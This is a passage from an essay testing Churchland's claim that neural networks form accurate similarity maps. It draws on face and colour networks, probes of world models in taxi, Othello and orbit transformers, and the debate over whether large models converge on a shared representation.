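although the correlation between the people's average points is zero on average. So a high score over all the photographs may show only that both networks put each person's photographs together, which the labels trained them to do.

Churchland's own similarity formula is even less sensitive. In this simplified case it gives about 0.93 for the people's average points. When Townsend applied it to the smaller networks, he got 0.94 for CAFE and 0.93 for Yale. These results suggest that the networks kept all the people roughly equally far apart, with small differences that varied from network to network. If so, the smaller networks may be better described as having hardly any map of resemblance between people than as having many conflicting ones.

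Townsend suggests that the smaller networks may have lacked the capacity to encode relations they weren't trained on. But the larger networks were also all the same size, while only 210 of the 5,460 pairs of smaller networks matched in size. Networks of different sizes can still agree, as the colour networks show, but a fairer test for faces would compare 25-unit networks only with each other.

Even where the larger networks agreed, it's unclear whether they were right. Townsend set out photographs of the people that one of these networks placed closest together and furthest apart. He doubted that viewers would agree with its ordering, but he didn't collect their judgments. The people's positions also didn't necessarily follow sex, whereas they did in the network Churchland used to illustrate his case. Unlike these networks, Churchland's had a middle layer that first learned to reproduce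 whole photographs, and it had separate outputs for male and female.

### How accuracy leaves the arrangement open

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that, in a large family of models, classifiers can have almost identical outputs and still arrange their categories differently. These models have a vector for each category. To score a category, the model multiplies the category's vector by the input's activation vector, number by number, and adds up the products. It then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

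Four categories at equal intervals around a circle illustrate the proof. In one network the order is cat, dog, ship, truck, and in the other it is cat, ship, dog, truck. Each category's vector points toward its own cluster of images. Suppose the activation vectors have length 1 and the category vectors have length 10. For a typical cat, the scores are 10 for cat, 0 for the two neighbouring categories and −10 for the opposite one, so both networks give "cat" a probability of about 0.9999. Their outputs differ mainly in whether "dog" or "ship" gets a probability of about 0.00005, which is a tiny difference. But the correlation between the two networks' distances is −0.5. Making the category vectors longer shrinks the difference in outputs toward zero without moving the activation vectors.

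If two such networks gave exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors spanned the whole space, one arrangement would have to be a stretched, sheared or rotated version of the other. If the probabilities are only nearly equal, the arrangements may not be related even in this way. Nielsen and colleagues also trained real classifiers on CIFAR-10, and some performed about equally well but had very different representations, apparently through a similar rearrangement of categories. In their experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, which fits Townsend's results for faces.

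More training doesn't necessarily remove the differences. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), 20 pairs of networks with different training histories went through the same final phase of 10,000 updates. By the end, average accuracy was 98.6 percent in one group and 98.5 percent in the other. The paper's score for the internal difference due to training history was still 0.15 (95 percent interval 0.14 to 0.16), where zero means no difference.

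Paired networks also gave different answers on 2.7 percent of inputs. Their two error rates add up to only 2.9 percent, so if all these figures come from the same test set, the networks must have made almost entirely different mistakes.

### Colours and an outside standard

Townsend's colour experiments come closer to testing Churchland's claim, because they compare the networks' maps with an outside standard rather than with another network. He used samples from the Munsell system, which arranges colours by hue, lightness and saturation to describe how people judge them. One set had 627 samples in five hues, and the other 1,269 samples in ten. He trained separate groups of 105 to 120 networks to classify each property. For the outside standard, he placed the hues at equal intervals around a circle and the levels of lightness and saturation along straight lines.

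| Task (first set of samples) | Correct on held-out samples | Agreement between networks | Match with Munsell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Lightness | 97.4% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Saturation | 80.9% | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The last two columns give average correlations for the distances between the categories' average points. All three correlations with Munsell on the second set were 0.97. The labels didn't include these distances, since mistaking red for yellow counted as just as wrong as mistaking red for green. So the networks arranged the categories roughly correctly without being directly taught to.

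The light readings already had some of this structure, which is part of the explanation. For hue, the average points in the middle layer correlated at 0.76 with the corresponding averages of the inputs. If two networks had nothing else in common, we would expect them to correlate at about 0.76 × 0.76, or 0.58. They correlated at 0.92, so training apparently added a good deal of common structure. The task also mattered. When Townsend compared all 627 samples, networks that sorted them by hue correlated at only 0.17 with networks that sorted them by lightness.

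Townsend didn't ask anyone to compare colours and used a simplified version of the Munsell system as his standard, so the match with human judgment is indirect. Five hues equally spaced around a circle have only two different distances between them, one for neighbours and one for all other pairs. They can also be ordered in only 12 ways, ignoring direction and starting point, so a network would get the order right by chance one time in twelve. The results for eight levels of lightness are stronger evidence, because eight items can be ordered along a line in 20,160 ways, counting an order and its reverse as the same.

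A high level of agreement didn't mean a high level of accuracy. The saturation networks agreed best about the average points but got almost a fifth of the held-out samples wrong. (When Townsend compared all the samples, they agreed least, at 0.81.)

### What changing the seed tests

Training the same network design on the same data with different seeds produces several maps from the same process. We need these to judge whether the process is reliable in Churchland's sense. If the maps vary widely, most of them can't be accurate maps of the same relation.

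We can put a number on this. After centring and rescaling, we can treat each network's list of distances as an arrow of length 1, so that the correlation between two networks is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. When the arrows point in many directions, their average is short, and no target can lie close to all of them. If n networks have an average correlation of r with one another, their average correlation with any target whatever is at most

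√( (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n )

For Townsend's 105 smaller face networks, r is 0.07 and the limit is 0.28. These networks therefore correlate poorly, on average, with the real similarities among the people in the photographs, whatever those are. Judged by correlation, training small networks to identify people is not a reliable way to build a map of facial similarity. They could score better on Churchland's formula if the people were about equally unlike one another. For the 20 larger CAFE networks, r is 0.81 and the limit is 0.91.

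The formula gives only an upper limit. The hue networks could have matched the Munsell circle at up to 0.96, and Townsend found that they matched it at 0.89, but he needed the circle to measure this. If he had compared the networks only with each other, he would have learned only how repeatable the process was. The larger face networks have been compared only with each other, so their maps might correlate with real facial similarity at 0.9 or at 0.1.

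Networks trained with different seeds still share their photographs, labels and design, any of which can lead them all to the same mistake. For example, Laakso and Cottrell's ten position-number networks agreed with one another at 0.94. The networks trained on light readings agreed among themselves almost as well, but the two groups correlated at only 0.3, so agreement within a group didn't show that training had found the true structure of colour. The formula gives √((1 + 0.3)/2), or 0.81, for one network from each group. At least one group's internal similarities therefore can't correlate with the real similarities among the colours much above 0.81, however many more seeds the researchers try.

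## Experiments in known worlds: checking a model's internal map

Townsend's colour experiments used the Munsell system as an outside standard, but only for a handful of categories. Other researchers have trained networks on worlds whose rules they know completely, such as a street plan, a board game or a simulated solar system. They can check a network's answers against those rules and separately check whatever map of the world it has learned.

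This gives a way to test whether Churchland's idea explains anything. Guarini and colleagues objected that accurate maps seem to add nothing if networks with different maps sort faces equally well. But if two networks do equally well in ordinary conditions, and only the one with the more accurate map still does well when conditions change, map accuracy would predict a failure that performance in ordinary conditions doesn't. Representational success would then help explain how networks perform.

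Researchers often call such a map a "world model". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) says that in work on networks that predict sequences, the term usually refers to a fairly simple mapping from internal activity to states of the world. Some researchers instead infer the map from a network's outputs, which can give a very different picture of the same network.

### A street map inferred from directions

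Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to give directions in Manhattan. A transformer receives a sequence of symbols called tokens and predicts the next one. Here, each sequence began with an origin and a destination, followed by moves such as "N" or "SE". The researchers generated the routes from a street plan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but never gave the networks the plan.

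One network trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with street lengths randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal next turn. Between 96 and 99 percent of their complete trips were valid, even for new pairs of origin and destination.

A model's legal moves can be weak evidence that it has an internal map. The researchers imagine a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, a program that keeps no record of the board and chooses among the seven columns at random makes a legal move in over 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

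The researchers therefore looked at longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same corner with the same destination ahead, the same continuations are legal after both. The researchers sampled continuations for such pairs of routes and checked whether the network accepted any of them after one route but rejected it after the other. The compression score is the share of pairs for which they found no such continuation. If two routes lead to different corners or have different destinations ahead, some continuations are legal after only one of them. The distinction score (strictly, its recall) is the share of these continuations that the network accepts after the correct route and rejects after the other.

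They also introduced detours by replacing some of the network's moves with randomly chosen legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

| | Shortest routes | Altered street lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Intersection correctly read by a probe | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction (recall) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
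| Valid trips, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 1% of moves replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 10% of moves replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |

The shortest-route training sequences average about 38 moves. If test trips are similar, about 68 percent of them (0.99^38) would have no detour at the 1 percent rate. The network completed 69 percent, so a single detour was apparently enough to make it fail on most trips that had one.

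The researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the outputs by tracing 6,400 generated trips over the real intersections. Their program added a non-existent street only when it couldn't otherwise draw a trip. Even for the random-walk network, the reconstructed map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When the researchers added random mistakes to correct trips at the network's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes alone don't explain the network's errors.

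All three networks predicted the next turn equally accurately, and the one with the best map scores handled detours best. This is weaker evidence for Churchland's view than it first appears, because that network's training could explain both its map scores and its success with detours. It was trained on random walks, which are full of pointless turns, so its training data already included detours.

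The scores also come from outputs and summarise what a network would do in many situations, so we should expect them to predict what it does in others. Churchland complained that we can't explain a rat's quick escape from a maze by knowledge that just consists in escaping quickly. For a similar reason, a map inferred from directions is a weak explanation of bad directions, although it can still be a useful warning.

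### The map inside the taxi network

The probe results in the table suggested that the activations contained more geographic information than the outputs showed. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) returned to the taxi experiment and found a faithful map inside the network. It also established, through targeted changes to the activations, that the network uses this map to navigate. The paper concludes that "a faithful map can coexist with unreliable navigation".

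The strange streets in the 2024 result belonged to a map that the researchers had reconstructed from mistaken trips, and the network's own map was better. So we can't explain the failed detours just by saying the network had a bad street map.

Churchland has a partial reply. If a detour makes the network lose track of the taxi's position, he can say that the network has a good map but the wrong location on it, an error his account covers. But if the network knows where the taxi is and chooses a bad route anyway, the accuracy of its representations doesn't explain the failure.

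### Reading and changing an Othello board

Before the taxi experiment, researchers had looked for internal maps in a simpler world, the board game Othello. Two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to continue lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. After it had trained on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. For a second network, trained on a much smaller collection of championship games, the rate was 5.17 percent.

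The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, misclassified more than 20 percent of squares. A probe with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7 percent at the model's best layer, compared with about 26 percent for the same method on an untrained network.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a linear probe works if it classifies discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The network predicts moves for black and white alternately, and it represents discs relative to the player about to move. The new probe reached 99.6 percent accuracy, while one for black and white stayed at about 75 percent.

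Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. No weighted sum of m and t equals this product, so a linear probe can fail to read a disc's colour even when the activations determine it completely, and a poor probe result doesn't necessarily mean that the model's map is poor.

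A probe can do well even if the network doesn't use what the probe reads. To test whether the network uses it, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe gave a different reading for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per case, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for boards that can't arise in legal play. Nanda and colleagues got a similar average, 0.10, just by adding the probe's direction to the activations. These experiments come close to meeting Shea's requirement that later processing be sensitive to the correspondence.

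Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete, correct board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. Altering the network's internal board still changed its late-game predictions, so it seems to combine several methods. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier research describes the network as first updating the board and then using it to find legal moves. That description is probably too simple for the end of the game.

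Later researchers have studied a wider range of networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) applies new probing methods to several language models, and *MetaOthello* (2026) includes networks trained on a mixture of games.

In their taxi paper, Vafa and colleagues also tested Li's two Othello networks with detours. Without detours, both networks completed every game legally. When random legal moves replaced a tenth of their choices, the network trained on random games completed 97 percent of games legally, while the one trained on championship games completed 5 percent.

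Here a map read from activations would have predicted the difference. Even at its best layer, Li's more flexible probe misclassified 9.4 percent of squares in the championship network, compared with 1.7 percent in the other. This somewhat supports Churchland, but the illegal-move rates of 5.17 and 0.01 percent were already a warning, and the two networks again had very different training data.

### Whether a map helps with new tasks

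Another way to change the conditions is to change the task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks that already predicted legal Othello moves, which means they trained them a little further on something new. They created 100 small datasets, each with 100 positions labelled 0 or 1 at random, except that move sequences leading to the same board always got the same label. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the network on each dataset and examined its answers for other move sequences.

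If a network relies on the board, it should give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same board, and often different answers when the boards differ. Two scores measure this, with 1 being perfect and 0 uninformative. The transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. The same design starting from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on 20 million games hadn't made the transformer rely more on the board in new tasks.

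The trained network tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, and even its wrong boards often implied the right set of legal moves. This is roughly what one would expect if the original training rewarded the network only for tracking as much of the board as the task required. These results don't contradict the successful probes, because a probe can read the board from a network's activations even if the network doesn't base new answers on it.

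The paper also reports that networks with better scores are better at learning real properties of the board, such as which colour has more discs. That would be good evidence that internal maps matter. The comparison covers ten networks (five designs, each with and without earlier training on Othello) and gives correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 for three tasks.

These correlations are reported without signs, though, and the ones for accuracy match the paper's tables only if they are negative. The combined score is the first score divided by one minus the second. An untrained recurrent network (an older design) therefore gets 0.228 / (1 − 0.990), or 22.8, by far the highest value, although it is among the worst at all three tasks. The trained transformer is among the best but gets only 1.9.

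The first score rises with accuracy on the new tasks (correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 across the ten networks), but the second falls as accuracy rises. Earlier training on Othello also raised the transformer's accuracy at identifying which colour had more discs from 75 to 96 percent, without improving either score. So this comparison gives little reason to think that the combined score predicts success on new tasks.

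### Orbits: two accurate maps of one world

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on planets. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer to predict the next positions. They measured its accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ (true − predicted)² / Σ (true − average)²

The network scored above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Its predictions were poor. When they used a program to search for formulas that fitted the network's outputs, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law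 from the outputs of a simple method that had access to the planets' true positions, velocities and masses, so the task was feasible.

The network had near-perfect ordinary accuracy but failed a closely related task. To find out why, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the network's initial vectors for positions. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins covering −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's distance from the Sun). A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86. If every bin counts equally, the typical error is 100/√12 × √0.14, or about 11 units, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network couldn't work out forces because its map of space was too poor.

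But a network with such a poor map could hardly predict orbits so well. Its later layers must recover positions much more accurately than this probe does, perhaps because the initial vectors encode them nonlinearly, as happened with the colours of Othello discs. Liu and colleagues allow for this possibility in principle, but reply that suitable settings produce a good linear map. This shows that a linear map is achievable, but it doesn't show that the original network lacked a nonlinear one.

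In their own networks, they entered the coordinates directly as numbers and varied how many past positions the network could use.

| Past positions available | Probe for force (R²) | Probe for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian, because it represents forces, and the second Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses. Both maps are accurate, since the simulated planets obey Newton's law and move in ellipses. But the Keplerian network predicted orbits better, which the researchers attribute to its greater resistance to noise. So representing the cause of the motion more precisely didn't make a network more reliable at the task it was trained for.

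The researchers speculate that a Newtonian network would do better in situations very different from its training data, but they didn't test this. One could add a second star, so that the orbits were no longer ellipses, and see which network failed first. If the Keplerian network did, we could explain its failure by what it represented, even though it had been more accurate before.

### Place and time in language models

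Large language models learn from text about the real world, where researchers can still look up many of the facts. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, entered names of places and dated items into Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. If A contains the activations and Y the true values, the probe's weights W minimise

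|Y − AW|² + λ|W|²

where the second term discourages large weights and so reduces overfitting. As Liu and colleagues describe the result, a world map can emerge when one projects a model's vectors onto a suitable plane.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) re-examined the smallest of these models using 17,381 places in the mainland United States and 29,503 songs, books and films from 1950 to 2020. It trained a new probe on half of each set and tested it on the other half. The probe looks for flexible functions of place or time that a weighted sum of the activations can predict. It can therefore find dates arranged along a curve, which a search for one straight axis might distort.

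Being able to read coordinates from a layer isn't quite Churchland's representational success. Suppose three towns lie along a road at 0, 1 and 5 km, and a layer with two units represents them as (0, 0), (1, 10) and (5, 0). The first unit gives their positions exactly, so a linear probe could recover them perfectly. But the second unit, which might track the language of the town's name, dominates the distances. The first two towns are about 10 apart in activation space, while the first and third are only 5 apart. By Churchland's standard, this layer is a bad map of the road if we count all its distances equally.

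A successful probe also doesn't show that a language model uses these coordinates to answer questions such as which of two cities lies further north. Researchers could test this by altering the coordinates, as in the Othello experiments, and checking whether the answers change accordingly. Without such a test, the probes show only that geographic information can be read from the activations, not that it makes the model's answers more reliable.

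### The same output from different internals

The taxi and Othello comparisons would be stronger if the networks had behaved identically in ordinary conditions. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares networks that produce the same output but are organised differently inside. Kumar and colleagues suspect that conventional training tends to produce what they call fractured, entangled representations. A fractured representation splits one regularity into several separate pieces. If the representation is also entangled, behaviours that should be independent affect one another.

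Imagine two networks that draw the same symmetrical face. One calculates how far each point is from the centre line and uses this distance for both halves, while the other has learned the left and right halves separately. Their pictures are identical, so we could not distinguish the networks using an accuracy score or a map inferred from the pictures. But if we change one weight to make an eye wider, both eyes widen in the first network and only one in the second.

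This is a good reason to look at a network's internals, but it doesn't yet show that the better-organised network is more reliable. The difference in organisation affects the output only when something changes, such as a weight, the task or the kind of input. Kumar and colleagues present their broader claim about trained networks as a hypothesis.

A more direct test of Churchland's idea would use many taxi networks trained on the same routes with different random seeds. Researchers could select the networks that did equally well on ordinary trips, measure the accuracy of the street maps in their activations, and then introduce detours. If the networks with worse maps got lost more often, map accuracy would explain a difference that neither performance on ordinary trips nor the training data could.

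## Comparisons of large models: whether agreement shows accuracy

Nobody has a complete set of rules for the photographs and text that large models learn from, so researchers can't check a large model's whole representation as they did with the Othello board. They can instead compare models with one another. If models with different designs and different training data arrange the same inputs in the same way, one possible explanation is that they have all found an arrangement that exists in the world.

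### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) explain agreement between models by proposing that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data, for different tasks, or from different kinds of input. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and a network that learns from enough of them supposedly recovers the things that cast them.

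The researchers mostly measured agreement by the share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common. They first compared 78 image models, grouped by performance on a standard set of visual tasks. Models in the more capable groups agreed with one another more than models in the weaker groups did.

The next comparison was between image models and language models. The language models couldn't take pictures as input, so the image models were given pictures from Wikipedia and the language models were given the captions. If an image model places a lighthouse near a harbour, a language model agrees with it when it places their captions near each other. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the image models. Agreement was highest for CLIP, but CLIP had learned from pictures together with their captions.

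The highest of these scores was only 0.16 out of 1, which means that two models shared an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours for each picture. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1 on a set of 1,024 pictures, so the agreement is above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining difference is just noise.

They suggest three causes of convergence:

- **Many tasks.** Fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so models that can do more have fewer options.
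- **Capacity.** If there is a best representation, a larger model is more likely to be able to reach it.
- **Simplicity.** Training favours simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this preference is stronger in larger models.

All three could lead models to agree, but only the first does much to explain why they would agree on something accurate, and only if the tasks depend on the real world. Huh and colleagues accept that a narrow task may reward shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

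Their mathematical argument is more specific. They imagine a world made up of separate events and a network that learns which observations tend to occur close together in time. After ideal training, the product of two observations' vectors equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log( P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

If a and b each occur in 10 percent of short periods and occur together in 4 percent, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log(0.04/0.01), or about 1.39. If they were independent, they would occur together in 1 percent of periods and their PMI would be 0. Now suppose each event can produce only one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either. Any two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the corresponding sentences, so an image network and a text network learn the same table of PMI values.

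Real captions aren't like this, since "a dog on a beach" fits thousands of photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and found in a preliminary test that more detailed captions agreed better with the pictures. Another problem is that the table records only how often things occur together in the observations. If people mostly photograph wolves in snow, wolves and snow will have a high PMI, and every network that learns the table perfectly will put them close together.

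### Four claims under one name

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, separate several claims that the Platonic hypothesis combines. Four of them matter here: that models share some structure, that they share more of it over time, that the shared structure is accurate, and that it is the fundamental structure of reality. The other three all depend on the claim that models share structure. But models could share more and more structure without its being accurate, and accurate structure need not be fundamental. (Their fifth claim is that accuracy is increasing.)

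Ramidi and Scharp think the evidence for shared structure is good. They describe an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues matched image categories to words without any paired examples, using only the distances within each model. This is much like laying one of Churchland's transparent maps over another. The resulting classifier got 51.1 percent of CIFAR-10 images right, compared with 10 percent for guessing. So the two kinds of model share enough structure to identify many of the categories, but the researchers still needed labels to measure the classifier's accuracy.

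Ramidi and Scharp reject the claim about fundamental reality. The word "dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster" in English models, its translation has similar neighbours in Portuguese models, and pictures of dragons lie near pictures of serpents. The models agree about dragons even though dragons don't exist. Ramidi and Scharp also point out that water at room temperature feels hot to a cold hand and cold to a warm one, so words like "hot" may describe people's experience more than anything fundamental.

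Ramidi and Scharp attribute the shared structure to patterns in human experience. People who go hiking see mountains and trails together, photograph them together and write about them together. This explains the agreement between pictures and text without assuming that either shows the world as it fundamentally is. It leaves open whether the shared structure is accurate, and Ramidi and Scharp take no position on that. The dragon example suggests that the answer depends on the target, since a model could be quite accurate about the stories people tell without being accurate about animals.

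### Null calibration

The claim that models share more structure as they improve depends on similarity scores that may not be comparable between small and large models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which model size raises these scores even when the models have nothing in common.

One is width, the number of units in a layer. If two layers have d units each and all the activity is independent random noise, a short calculation shows that linear CKA over n inputs will be about

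d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, this chance level is 0.11 for layers of 128 units and 0.80 for layers of 4,096. Width usually has a smaller effect in a trained network, because the units don't vary independently, but it still raises the chance level. The neighbour score has a much lower chance level, k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width.

Greater depth can also raise the reported similarity between models by chance. Researchers seldom know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 40-layer models have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

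Null calibration corrects for both effects by measuring how high the score would be by chance:

1. Calculate the score with each picture paired with its own caption.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that the lighthouse may now go with a sentence about football, and calculate the score again. Repeat this, say, 200 times.
3. Put all 201 scores in order, including the original one, and take the 191st as the threshold τ. If the pictures and captions were really unrelated, the original score would exceed τ at most 5 percent of the time.
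4. Convert the original score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to 0 if s is below τ.

Researchers who report the highest score over all pairs of layers have to calibrate that maximum. They shuffle the captions 200 times, applying each shuffle to every layer, and use the highest score from each shuffle to set the threshold.

Suppose that a pair of small models scores 0.32 with a threshold of 0.15, and a pair of large models scores 0.84 with a threshold of 0.80. Both pairs have a calibrated score of 0.20, because (0.32 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15) and (0.84 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) both equal 0.20, even though the raw scores make the large models seem far more alike.

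Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of image and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. They found the same contrast when they compared video models with text models.

They therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. It holds that models are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement. They also tested a version of CKA that considers only short distances, and it showed no agreement after calibration, which suggests that the models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

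Huh and colleagues relied mainly on neighbours, so this removes less of the original evidence than it may seem to. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) notes that the original paper reported only a very weak trend for CKA. But the result matters for Churchland, whose standard of accuracy is relative distance. A road map that puts every town next to the right neighbours but gets the distances wrong would be inaccurate by that standard, even if all publishers printed the same map.

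### Which structure converges

Later papers dispute both halves of the Aristotelian hypothesis. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the trend in CKA may disappear because of how Gröger and colleagues calibrated the highest score over layers. The highest score expected by chance grows with a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its activity varies.

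The table gives an invented example of how this could hide real agreement. Each model has a middle layer with a low chance level and a late layer with a high one.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer: score (threshold) | 0.50 (0.10) | 0.55 (0.10) |
| Late layer: score (threshold) | 0.47 (0.45) | 0.54 (0.52) |
| Calibrated score, middle layer only | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Calibrated score, highest over both layers | 0.09 | 0.06 |

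The highest score comes from the middle layer, but the highest chance scores come from the late layer. The method therefore compares the middle layer's score with the late layer's threshold, which makes an increase in agreement look like a decrease.

Something like this seems to have happened with LLaMA-1, a family of language models. Calibration changed its trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from each model's features separately, without measuring how well the models matched. When they chose the middle or last layer in advance, the calibrated trend kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right. The calibrated maximum is still a valid test of whether two models are related, but it is a poor measure of how the relation changes with size.

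Bangachev and colleagues also question whether chance alone explains the effect of width. They assume that each input has a few attributes and that a model represents each attribute as a direction in activation space. A wider layer has room for directions that interfere less with one another, so wider models could really be more alike. Under these assumptions, two inputs are neighbours if they share enough attributes, but the distance between them also depends on how much weight each network gives to each attribute. This would explain why strong models agree more on neighbours than on distances.

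*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these differences, the paper compares minimum spanning trees. Such a tree connects all the inputs without loops, using the shortest possible total length of links. It covers the whole space, but two trees can be compared by the links they share, without comparing the lengths of those links.

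They found that larger models shared more links as well as more neighbours, even after calibration. They then reduced the credit for a shared link if its length differed between the models, multiplying it by

e^(−|log(first length / second length)| / τ)

after rescaling both spaces. (This τ sets how strict the comparison is and has nothing to do with the threshold in null calibration.) As they made the comparison stricter, agreement fell and the trend with size flattened, both for trees and for neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on distances.

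However, their middle and strict settings are very demanding. At the middle setting, where τ is 0.01, a 1 percent difference in length reduces the credit to 0.37. At the strict setting, where τ is 0.0001, a 0.01 percent difference does the same, so models with nearly the same geometry could still fail. At the most tolerant setting, where τ is 1, a 10 percent difference reduces the credit only to 0.91.

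Shi and colleagues doubt that the trees show much about global structure. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 percent of the links shared by the image and language models. The remaining shared links were more common than expected by chance, but there was no established trend with model size.

Even the agreement on neighbours depends on the number of inputs. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, a 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues, the neighbour score collapsed on larger collections. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to scale. The ten nearest pictures among 1,000 are the closest 1 percent, but among 100,000 they are the closest 0.01 percent, so the score depends on much finer differences. In several of Shi and colleagues' tests, the score stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the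 collection. The models may therefore agree on broad similarities, such as dogs being more like wolves than like ships, but disagree about which of 500 dogs is most like a given dog.

### Agreement without training and without success

Null calibration rules out chance, but two models can agree for other reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems testing mathematics, science, common sense and the ability to avoid popular misconceptions, and checked some results on two larger models. The average CKA was higher between untrained copies of the models with random weights (0.864) than between the trained models (0.612).

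Chance alone can't explain this result. Usama and Chang also found that untrained networks shared more of their five nearest neighbours than trained ones did (0.592 against 0.435), where chance would give less than 0.01. More plausibly, even a random network responds to the words it receives, so two problems with nearly the same wording will produce similar activity in almost any network of this type. Null calibration would not correct for this, because shuffling the problems removes the effect of wording from the chance baseline too. To find out how much agreement comes from learning, researchers need untrained networks as a second baseline.

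Training could still add common structure despite this result. It could replace similarities in wording with similarities in meaning, so the models might agree less overall but for a better reason. Still, the untrained networks show that a high score is possible when no model has learned anything.

Usama and Chang then grouped the problems by how many of the 14 models solved them.

| Comparison | CKA |
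|---|---|
| Hard problems (solved by 0–4 models) | 0.897 |
| Easy problems (solved by 10–14 models) | 0.830 |
| Both models wrong | 0.959 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.935 |
| Both models right | 0.897 |

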